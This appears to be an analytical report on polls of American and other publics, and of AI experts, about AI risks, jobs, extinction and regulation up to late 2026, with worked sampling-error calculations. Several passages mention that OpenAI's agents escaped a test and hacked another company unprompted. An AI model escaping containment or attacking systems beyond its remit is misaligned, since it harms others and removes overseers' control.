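Other polls show the same pattern. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that American voters were 35 points more likely to say AI hurts job creation than to say it helps. The margin was only five points for AI's effect on people's daily lives. Exceptions include the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported in The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

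The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025 gives the best clue to where the gap comes from, because it included a question about the average American as well as questions about society and the respondent. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for each. It was rated "very" or "extremely" risky for society by 48.6 per cent, for the average American by 34.7 per cent and for themselves by 24.1 per cent. When the question was about benefits, the three shares hardly differed, at 25.5, 22.7 and 25.3 per cent. Respondents therefore expected AI to do them about as much good as it did other people, but less harm.

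People tend to think that illness and accidents are more likely to happen to others. The same optimism about oneself could explain the drop of about 11 points between the questions about the average American and the respondent, but not the drop of about 14 points between the questions about society and the average American, because neither of those is about the respondent.

Some harms fall on society without falling on a typical person. AI could swing an election, for example, without much changing the average American's own life. People also judge their own lives from experience and society mostly from the news, which covers AI hacking attacks but not the time AI saves people. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, uses AI to create assignments and is deeply concerned about its effects on children. She may be right both to use it and to worry. Extinction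 is the clearest exception to this reasoning, because it would harm her as well as society.

Questions about jobs show the same gap, but part of it arises because the figures include people without jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. In the centre's previous survey, in February and March 2026, only 29 per cent were worried about losing their own job or working hours to AI. But 30 per cent of respondents were not working, and about 41 per cent of those who were working were worried.

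### How wording changes the majority

Pollsters who ask whether AI is good or bad get very different majorities depending on the answers they offer.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Neither, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October 2026 | AI's effect on society | 57% | 42% | about 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos in The Straits Times, September 2026 | AI's effect on society | 39% | 11% | about 50% |
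| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 39% | 18% | 43% |

Annenberg's respondents could say that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 35 per cent did, while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side. This probably explains much of the gap between 57 and 39 per cent, though the polls also differ in their samples and in the period they asked about. In late February and early March, NBC News asked the same 1,000 voters two versions of the question. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57 per cent said AI's costs outweighed its benefits, but only 46 per cent had a negative view of AI.

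Answers can also depend on which kind of AI the question names. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.6 per cent considered "artificial intelligence" very or extremely risky for society, but 40.3 per cent said so of "generative AI", the kind that writes text and makes pictures. The researchers had introduced the first term with a description that mentioned the military, law enforcement and machines replacing people, and the second as a tool that makes new content.

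The AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. In the same survey, 84 per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

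These figures probably exaggerate how settled people's views are. Some respondents will agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5 per cent agreed that AI would have harmful unintended consequences and 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Those opinions are compatible, but a pollster who had asked about only one would have reported a very different public mood. The institute's statement about Congress also combines two claims, so a person who accepts only one has no good way to answer. None of the three statements mentioned any drawbacks, and few people would object to an off switch without being told what it would take to guarantee one.

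The institute's forced-choice questions are more informative. It offered voters a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves such systems safe. The ban won 63 per cent support when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative changed from unregulated data centres to ones under AI rules. Still, government oversight won a majority in all eight wordings of the question that the institute tried, with support ranging from 59 to 78 per cent.

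The institute's results by age are harder to trust. It found that 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In the ABC, AP-NORC, Wisconsin and Annenberg polls, younger people were more negative than older people. The polls asked different questions, but they also used different kinds of samples. The institute used volunteer panels, and it gave less weight to answers from people who failed its attention checks instead of removing them.

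Support for caution also shrinks when the question names a specific drawback. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent said the opposite. Respondents could choose safety without accepting any particular sacrifice. A CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, held from 14 to 18 October, asked them to weigh a pause in developing advanced AI against falling behind China. According to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, a much smaller majority, 52 per cent, wanted companies to pause until Congress adopts safety rules, and 32 per cent wanted them to continue.

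### Two questions about extinction

In mid-September, news sites reported that most Americans thought AI could wipe out humanity. In the ABC poll a month later, 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. The two polls' results are more similar than they appear, so the difference does not necessarily mean that people had become less worried.

The research firm Public First carried out the earlier poll for Politico, surveying 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* added up all three to get 63 per cent. The ABC figure combines only the answers "high" and "very high", the top of its scale, according to 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese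 report on the poll. Leaving the moderate answers out of the Politico figure as well lowers it to 37 per cent, four points above ABC's.

The timing could account for those four points, because Public First was interviewing people when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump called the danger a hoax. The different samples and answer options could also account for them.

Headlines saying that AI "could" destroy humanity add to the confusion, because a person who puts the chance at 1 per cent can truthfully say the same and still deny that the risk is high. Answers such as "moderate" or "significant" also can't be turned into probabilities. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times. A 10 per cent chance of rain is low, but many people would call a 10 per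 cent chance of extinction very high. Two respondents to the Politico poll who shared his estimate might therefore have answered differently, one choosing "moderate" and the other "significant", depending on what they compared it with.

The answers of the 17 per cent who chose "almost certainly" are also hard to take literally. If one adult in six expected AI to destroy humanity soon, more than 1 per cent would presumably name technology when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. Some may have been thinking of a distant future. Others may have chosen the strongest answer to show how much they dislike AI, or clicked without much thought.

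### What people think AI is

A respondent's answer about the risks of AI depends on what they think AI is. More than half of the people in the 30-country Ipsos survey said they had a good understanding of AI, but this was their own assessment.

Eom and colleagues tested more directly whether people know that chatbots make things up, or "hallucinate". About three quarters of their American respondents knew that an AI can be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53.3 per cent said they had seen one give a wrong answer that sounded real. Fewer, 39.7 per cent, said they knew what people meant by hallucinating. About 18 per cent wrongly believed that a well-written prompt will always get the truth out of an AI, and another 31 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed.

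People were more divided about whether AI can act on its own. In the same survey, 41.5 per cent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and about a third disagreed. This belief may be one reason why more people fear misuse by humans than AI acting alone, since a machine that only follows orders can help a criminal but can't escape from its owners. The survey took place before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test, so the answers might be different now. Respondents also wanted, by 65 per cent to 11, to hold AI systems responsible for the consequences of their decisions. It would be odd to hold a tool responsible if it only obeys, though some respondents may have meant the companies.

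When people describe their worries about AI in their own words, many of the dangers they name are familiar. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* reports frequent concern about deepfakes (realistic fake pictures and recordings) and about people losing the ability to think for themselves. One man wrote that he already couldn't believe most of what he saw on the internet. Some respondents also feared that AI would become too advanced.

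Ron Theusch, the truck driver who fears for his job, also told the AP about "Terminator", "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that people relate to it. His remark shows that a film can give people an image of the danger, but it is much weaker evidence that films cause the worry, because his own main concern was self-driving trucks.

### Whether the public is dismissive

Few Americans are dismissive of AI in the sense of thinking it harmless. In the Wisconsin survey, 14.4 per cent said AI was not risky or mostly not risky for society. Most Americans also question the industry's motives. In a May 2026 YouGov poll, 78 per cent said AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to increase the companies' own power, according to CBS News (2026). But 71 per cent also thought the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances.

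Capability scepticism is harder to find in these polls, because pollsters seldom ask how powerful AI will become. The evidence they collect is mixed. In the ABC poll, only 20 per cent saw a big chance of AI making people more productive, and 38 per cent saw little or no chance, yet 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. These answers seem inconsistent, because machines usually eliminate jobs by letting fewer people produce the same amount. Respondents may have taken "more productive" to mean harder-working. Or they may have formed a general dislike of AI and then rated every benefit low and every risk high. If they did, their answers are weak evidence of what they think the technology can do.

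People can also doubt AI when a pollster asks them to assume it is capable. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people how they would want their medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3 per cent wanted the AI alone, while 81 per cent wanted both an AI and a human. Wanting a second reader is a sensible precaution, even for someone who thinks the AI reads scans well. But the public does tend to expect slower AI progress than experts do, according to Stanford HAI.

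The charge that the public is dismissive of AI fits best when it concerns priorities. In an April 2026 poll for the news company Puck, which let American voters choose two issues from a list, 46 per cent chose the cost of living and 3 per cent chose artificial intelligence (Puck, 2026). Because AI was on the list, the low figure can't be explained by voters forgetting about it. They may still have thought AI dangerous, since someone who can't pay this month's rent has good reason to put that first. The poll also predates the hacking incidents and public warnings of the following summer and autumn. But it gave politicians in April reason to think that voters worried about AI were unlikely to decide their vote on it.

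## How public opinion has moved with use, news and accidents

In April 2025, 59 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more good than harm for "medical advances". In March 2026, 43 per cent said the same about "health care". Because the pollster asked about different things, the lower figure does not show that confidence fell. People can expect AI to help find new drugs and still not want it deciding their insurance claims.

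### Concern since the arrival of ChatGPT

Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In November 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited, though that version of the question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. With the current wording, the figure was 38 per cent in December 2022, 52 per cent in the summer of 2023 and 52 per cent in June 2026.

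Nearly all of the rise therefore came in the roughly eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next three years AI systems improved greatly, but the overall figure barely changed. The figures by age come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| More concerned than excited | Dec 2022 | Summer 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
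| All adults | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In early 2023 people were trying chatbots for the first time and also reading warnings about extinction. The age figures suggest that the news affected opinion more than use did. Concern rose by 16 points among people over 50 and by 13 points among those under 30, although older people used AI much less. Even in April 2025, 47 per cent of baby boomers told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they never used AI tools, compared with 22 per cent of Generation Z, the youngest adults.

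Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. These changes are probably too large to be chance. The share of young people who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years also rose, from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026.

The share of people who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. The margin of error for a change between the two polls is 4 to 5 points, so the 11-point rise is too large to be sampling error alone. Part of the rise came from people forming an opinion, as the share without one fell from 18 to 11 per cent. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting more harm also rose, from 54 to 62 per cent.

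This rise was very small among people in households earning under $50,000 a year, where the share expecting more harm went from 59 per cent in 2025 to 60 per cent in 2026. In households earning over $200,000, it went from 30 to 41 per cent. The share of employed people concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete also rose, from 21 to 30 per cent, after staying about level between 2023 and 2025.

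Opinion has not always moved in the same direction. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) reports three RMG Research polls that asked registered voters whether "AI programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. In June 2023, 35 per cent said good and 34 per cent said bad. The split was 48 to 28 in July 2025 and 41 to 40 in December 2025. Voters therefore became more favourable during the two years when Pew's figure stayed flat, then lost most of that gain within five months. The July result may have been a fluke, but three polls are too few to tell.

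### Whether a three-point rise means anything

In Ipsos polling for Reuters, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August 2026 to 39 per cent in September. The Straits Times noted that the September figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March. The heads of the AI companies had called for a slowdown between the two polls, but the timing alone does not show that this caused the rise.

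Ipsos interviewed 1,277 adults in September, and Ipsos (2026) lists 1,262 for a similar poll in June. Suppose, then, that each of two polls had 1,300 respondents chosen at random. If a share *p* of the population holds a view, the standard error of a poll of *n* people, which is roughly how far its result typically falls from the true figure, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Taking *p* as 0.375, halfway between the two results, gives

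√(0.375 × 0.625 / 1,300) ≈ 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points.

Both polls have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is larger:

√(1.34² + 1.34²) ≈ 1.9 points.

The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.7 points. A rise of 3 points is within that margin, so the true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 6.7. If nobody had changed their mind, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in nine.

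Real polls are slightly less precise than this, because pollsters weight some respondents more heavily than others to match the population. The published percentages are also rounded, so the measured rise could have been as small as 2 points. Each poll would need about 2,000 respondents for a measured change of 3 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and about 4,100 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true change of that size.

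The September figure is therefore weak evidence that opinion had worsened. Quinnipiac found no worsening when it polled 1,202 people in the same month. Fifty-three per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 per cent in March, according to *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet.

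### After the break-ins

Public concern about losing control of AI changed little even after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company, and AI researchers resigned in alarm. In an October poll, 62 per cent of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

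Government Technology reported that 58 per cent of all adults agreed in August 2025 and 20 per cent disagreed. Comparing these figures with those for registered voters cannot establish a rise, because the two groups are different.

More than a third of voters had not agreed, so the explanation cannot be a literal ceiling, in which everyone who could be persuaded already had been. Voters can agree about AI in much larger numbers, as 84 per cent did in the same October poll when they called it a threat to American workers. In August 2025 about a fifth of adults had neither agreed nor disagreed that AI could risk humanity's future, so there were still plenty of people whom the summer's events could have persuaded.

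A better explanation is that the people most likely to be impressed by the break-ins had expected something like them. As early as May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The question was worded differently, so the figure cannot be used to measure a trend, but it shows that the belief was already common. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of adults expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Someone who already thought so would have learned little from the news that some AI agents had got out. A doubter could see the episode as an ordinary failure of computer security, since nobody had died and people had regained control.

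The Reuters question is also poorly suited to detecting growing alarm, since even a voter who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can agree that AI "could" risk humanity's future. Other polls ask whether such an outcome is likely, which is a stronger claim. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, 27 per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Repeating that question in October might have shown a change that the Reuters question missed.

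Inattention is a less convincing explanation. In September 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and the question was about the slowdown, not the hacking, but it would be surprising if most voters had heard nothing about the hacking. They may still have heard about it without thinking much about what it implies, since only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues.

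Sampling error could hide a small change. The margin of error was 3.2 points for registered voters in Ipsos's June poll and 1.5 points for all adults in the much larger August 2025 poll. If the October poll was about the size of the June one, the margin of error for the change would be at least 3.5 points. The break-ins could then have persuaded an extra 3 per cent of voters without this showing in the polls, but they are very unlikely to have persuaded an extra 10 per cent who still held the view in October.

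People's answers can change within a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose by about 12 points, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Individual answers about AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two surveys, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. So quite a few people changed their answers to that question, in ways that largely cancelled out.

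The steady 62 per cent could also reflect opposing shifts that cancelled out. The break-ins may have frightened some voters while President Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax reassured others. Concern may also have jumped in July and faded by October, which two readings 14 months apart could not show. Even if the share had risen, the cause would have been hard to identify, because the hacking, the resignations, the companies' appeals and the fights over data centres all happened within a few months. Interviewing the same people before and after an event would help, but it would not establish the cause, since people who follow AI news differ from people who don't.

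### Use, knowledge and trust

People who use AI a lot view it more favourably than those who use it less. In Annenberg's June–July survey, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 40 per cent of light users and 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on more than 10,000 Americans, likewise describes the most frequent users as a small group with very positive opinions.

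Heavy users in the Annenberg survey were about as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy. On jobs, 57 per cent of heavy users and 58 per cent of non-users expected a negative effect, and on privacy the figures were 69 and 68 per cent. The groups differed much more on education, where 31 per cent of heavy users and 49 per cent of non-users expected harm. People can learn from using a chatbot that it explains algebra well, but not what employers will do with it.

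People who think they understand AI seem to expect both more good and more harm from it. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 40 per cent of those who said they knew "a great deal" about AI thought it would do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 22 per cent of those who said they knew "hardly anything". But half of the first group were also very concerned about AI, compared with 31 per cent of the second.

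*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) seems to contradict this. Across several studies, people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They were more likely to find it magical, and they felt awe when it did something that seemed to require a human mind. They did not think it more capable or more ethical than better-informed people did. The difference in willingness was smaller for tasks that people don't think of as distinctively human.

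The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Tully and her colleagues measured what people knew about AI and whether they wanted to use it, while Quinnipiac asked how much people felt they knew and whether AI would do harm. A person can feel well informed after a month with a chatbot without having learned how it works. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), which reports a survey of 5,154 adults, quotes the researcher Katherine Ognyanova as saying that use appears to raise confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

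None of this shows that using AI makes people trust it. People who already like AI are more likely to try it, and people who dislike it may stop using it. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of non-users rose from 16 to 21 per cent. The share expecting a negative effect rose from 46 to 54 per cent among non-users and fell from 34 to 29 per cent among heavy users. Users may have grown more positive about AI while non-users grew more worried. But the same shifts could have occurred without anyone changing their opinion, if some disillusioned users had stopped using AI and so been counted as non-users in the second survey.

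Money and work can also produce the correlation between using AI and fearing it less. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 62 per cent of workers in households earning over $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11 per cent in those earning under $50,000. The richer group was also much less likely to expect harm, and may be less afraid because they have savings, regardless of what they have learned from using AI.

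The national trends don't suggest that using AI reliably makes people trust it either. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, although the wording of the question changed. Pew's measure of concern stayed level over that period. Quinnipiac found that the share using AI for research rose from 37 to 51 per cent in the same year that more people came to expect harm. Using AI might still calm people, but bad news might have outweighed that effect. Separating the two would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to use AI.

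### Parties and age groups

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but the gap has closed. In 2023, Pew found that 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

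By late 2026 Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans on most questions. In the October poll reported by ABC News, 63 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. In September, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times. The parties already differed in June, when 61 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans feared that AI would put someone in their household out of work, as The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports.

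This division is real, but majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. CBS News concluded from its September poll that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and that people's expectations about jobs better predicted their pessimism. According to The Blaze, Politico's poll in the same week found that 17 per cent of people on the left and 17 per cent on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. They differed more on whether to pause AI, which 58 per cent on the left and 44 per cent on the right wanted.

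In 2022, adults under 30 were the age group least concerned about AI in Pew's series, but by 2026 they were about as concerned as people over 65. In the October ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over.

Politicians may have caused some of the party gap. People often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from leaders they already trust, and Republicans became less concerned in the period when Trump, an AI enthusiast, returned to office. But they may also have felt safer because their party was in charge. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

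Party leaders' views can't explain the whole shift, because independents, who have no party leader to follow, moved the most in Quinnipiac's polls. The share of independents expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 41 per cent in 2025 to 58 per cent in 2026, while the share rose from 46 to 52 per cent among Republicans and from 50 to 59 per cent among Democrats.

The effect of Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026 is even harder to determine. In the Politico poll, which was under way when he wrote them, 34 per cent on the right and 43 per cent on the left saw at least a significant risk of AI destroying humanity. That gap was 9 points, and in ABC's October poll it was apparently 16. But respondents chose from different answers in the two polls, and Politico's grouped them by their 2024 vote instead of their party. Even with identical questions, a 7-point difference would prove little.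 With margins of error like those in Ipsos's June poll, 4.9 points for Republicans and 5.3 for Democrats, a change in the gap would have to exceed about 10 points to stand out from chance, because it combines the errors of four estimates.

Republican voters have also heard conflicting advice on AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, wants federal action. In the October Reuters poll, 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, and a third said Trump's administration was not taking the risks seriously enough.

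## Where experts and the public disagree

In 2024, 56 per cent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. The experts still shared several of the public's worries. In another large survey, about half of the AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 10 per cent or more.

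### Pew's paired surveys

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compares the views of 5,410 adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. Pew Research Center drew the experts from people who had written papers or given talks for 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, lived in the United States, and said that their work or research related to AI. They included specialists in AI's business uses, social effects and ethics as well as technical experts. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the adult population, but it had no reliable description of the whole profession to weight the experts' answers by, so the expert figures describe only those who replied.

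The percentages below are the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect on each area. They come from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

| Area | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Schools | 61% | 24% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
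| News | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Many adults who didn't expect a positive effect expected a mixed one or were unsure. Asked about the country as a whole, 35 per cent of adults expected a negative effect, 33 per cent expected equally good and bad effects, and 16 per cent were unsure. Among experts, 15 per cent expected a negative effect.

The difference between expert and public views on employment is less one-sided than the table suggests. Overall, 64 per cent of the public and 39 per cent of experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs. But 62 per cent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public. Experts were also more pessimistic about lawyers' jobs, while the public was more pessimistic about teachers'. Experts who expect fewer truck-driving jobs may still expect other work to replace those lost.

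All these answers date from August to October 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test. The website Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good and about 29 per cent expected it to be bad. In an ABC News poll of the public that began on 9 October, 57 per cent called AI bad for society. The gap between experts and the public has therefore probably persisted after the events of 2026, but the two questions differ, and a sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about 10 points even if Cybernews had chosen it at random.

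### Greater expectations and less fear

On most questions, experts expected more from AI than the public did. In the Pew Research Center surveys, 74 per cent of experts and 17 per cent of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive. This is evidence against one possible explanation for why experts are calmer, which is that they see AI systems fail every day and think the systems will never be capable enough to be dangerous.

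The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer project that collects forecasts from specialists and the public, found a similar difference. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on surveys of AI researchers. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). The typical expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

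*Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Philipp Brauner of RWTH Aachen University and his colleagues, who recruited 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mainly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each participant rated a random selection from 71 scenarios for the next ten years, which ranged from AI tutoring students to machines destroying humanity. They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall.

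On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did, but also as less risky and more beneficial. The experts' views ranged from very favourable to very unfavourable depending on the scenario, whereas the public viewed nearly all the scenarios with similar concern. The answers date from early 2023, when most people had only just heard of chatbots, so the public may now distinguish more between scenarios.

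The public's worry therefore can't simply come from a stronger belief in powerful AI. Experts seem to expect a great deal from AI as a tool, while the public is readier to imagine it acting on its own. The German public took a total loss of human control seriously, while the experts thought such outcomes very unlikely. In the United States, 40 per cent of adults believed AI would be able to think for itself within 20 years, and 48 per cent of experts called this unlikely. OpenAI's agents have since attacked another company without being told to, which is closer to what the public imagined, although it doesn't show that the agents think for themselves in whatever sense respondents meant.

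Many AI scientists who see high benefits in AI also see high risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 40.9 per cent saw both, compared with 21.2 per cent in a matching survey of the public. Another 20.6 per cent of the scientists were simply positive about AI, compared with 4.4 per cent of the public.

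### Worries that both groups share

Among both American experts and the American public, about one person in ten expected AI to be good for elections, while 61 per cent of the experts and 50 per cent of the public expected it to do harm. More than half of each group also expected it to harm the news that people get. Stanford HAI lists personal relationships as another area of agreement, but the agreement is only partial. While 57 per cent of the public were highly concerned that AI would leave people less connected to each other, 37 per cent of experts were.

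Experts and the public also want similar things from governments and companies. McClain and colleagues found that 55 per cent of adults and 57 per cent of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Majorities of both groups worried more about too little government regulation than about too much. Although experts were far more hopeful about the technology, 55 per cent of them had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59 per cent of the public.

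In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries and compared their answers with those the British public gave in 2023. Asked to choose from a list of AI's possible harms, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. Among the British public, 36 per cent did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers. The comparison is rough because the public sample was only British, but the researchers in Britain answered much like the rest.

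### Researchers' estimates of the worst outcome

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

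A few very high answers are enough to produce a gap like this. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The median, the midpoint of the ordered answers, is 5 per cent. The mean is the sum of the answers, 162, divided by ten, or 16.2 per cent. The two most worried people contribute 120 of the 162 points. If the person who said 80 had said 41, the median would still be 5 per cent, but the mean would fall to 12.3 per cent.

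The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. But someone who didn't know which researchers to believe, and so weighted them equally, would arrive at the mean. Based on the 2023 answers, that person would put the chance of catastrophe at about one in six, even though at least half of the researchers put it at one in twenty or less.

Newspapers dropped most of this detail. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines all gave some version of the claim that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. A single figure doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed, and the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

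AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question about extinction or loss of power, the mean answer was 18.3 per cent, about two points higher than in 2023, but the median had doubled to 10 per cent.

The doubling looks more dramatic than it was, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of 10 per cent or more. If two in every hundred had said 5 per cent instead of 10, the median would have been below 10. More strikingly, 26 per cent put the chance at 25 per cent or higher.

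These estimates are compatible with the hopefulness that Pew found, because a researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe can still think a good outcome much more likely. Researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. But most researchers, 72 per cent, wanted more research on AI safety.

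### Whether the question produces the answer

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction at all. They argue that the question treats researchers as if they had special insight into the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and gives them no chance to describe the dangers in their own terms. They also point out that the organisation AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

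O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1 per cent who named hype. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

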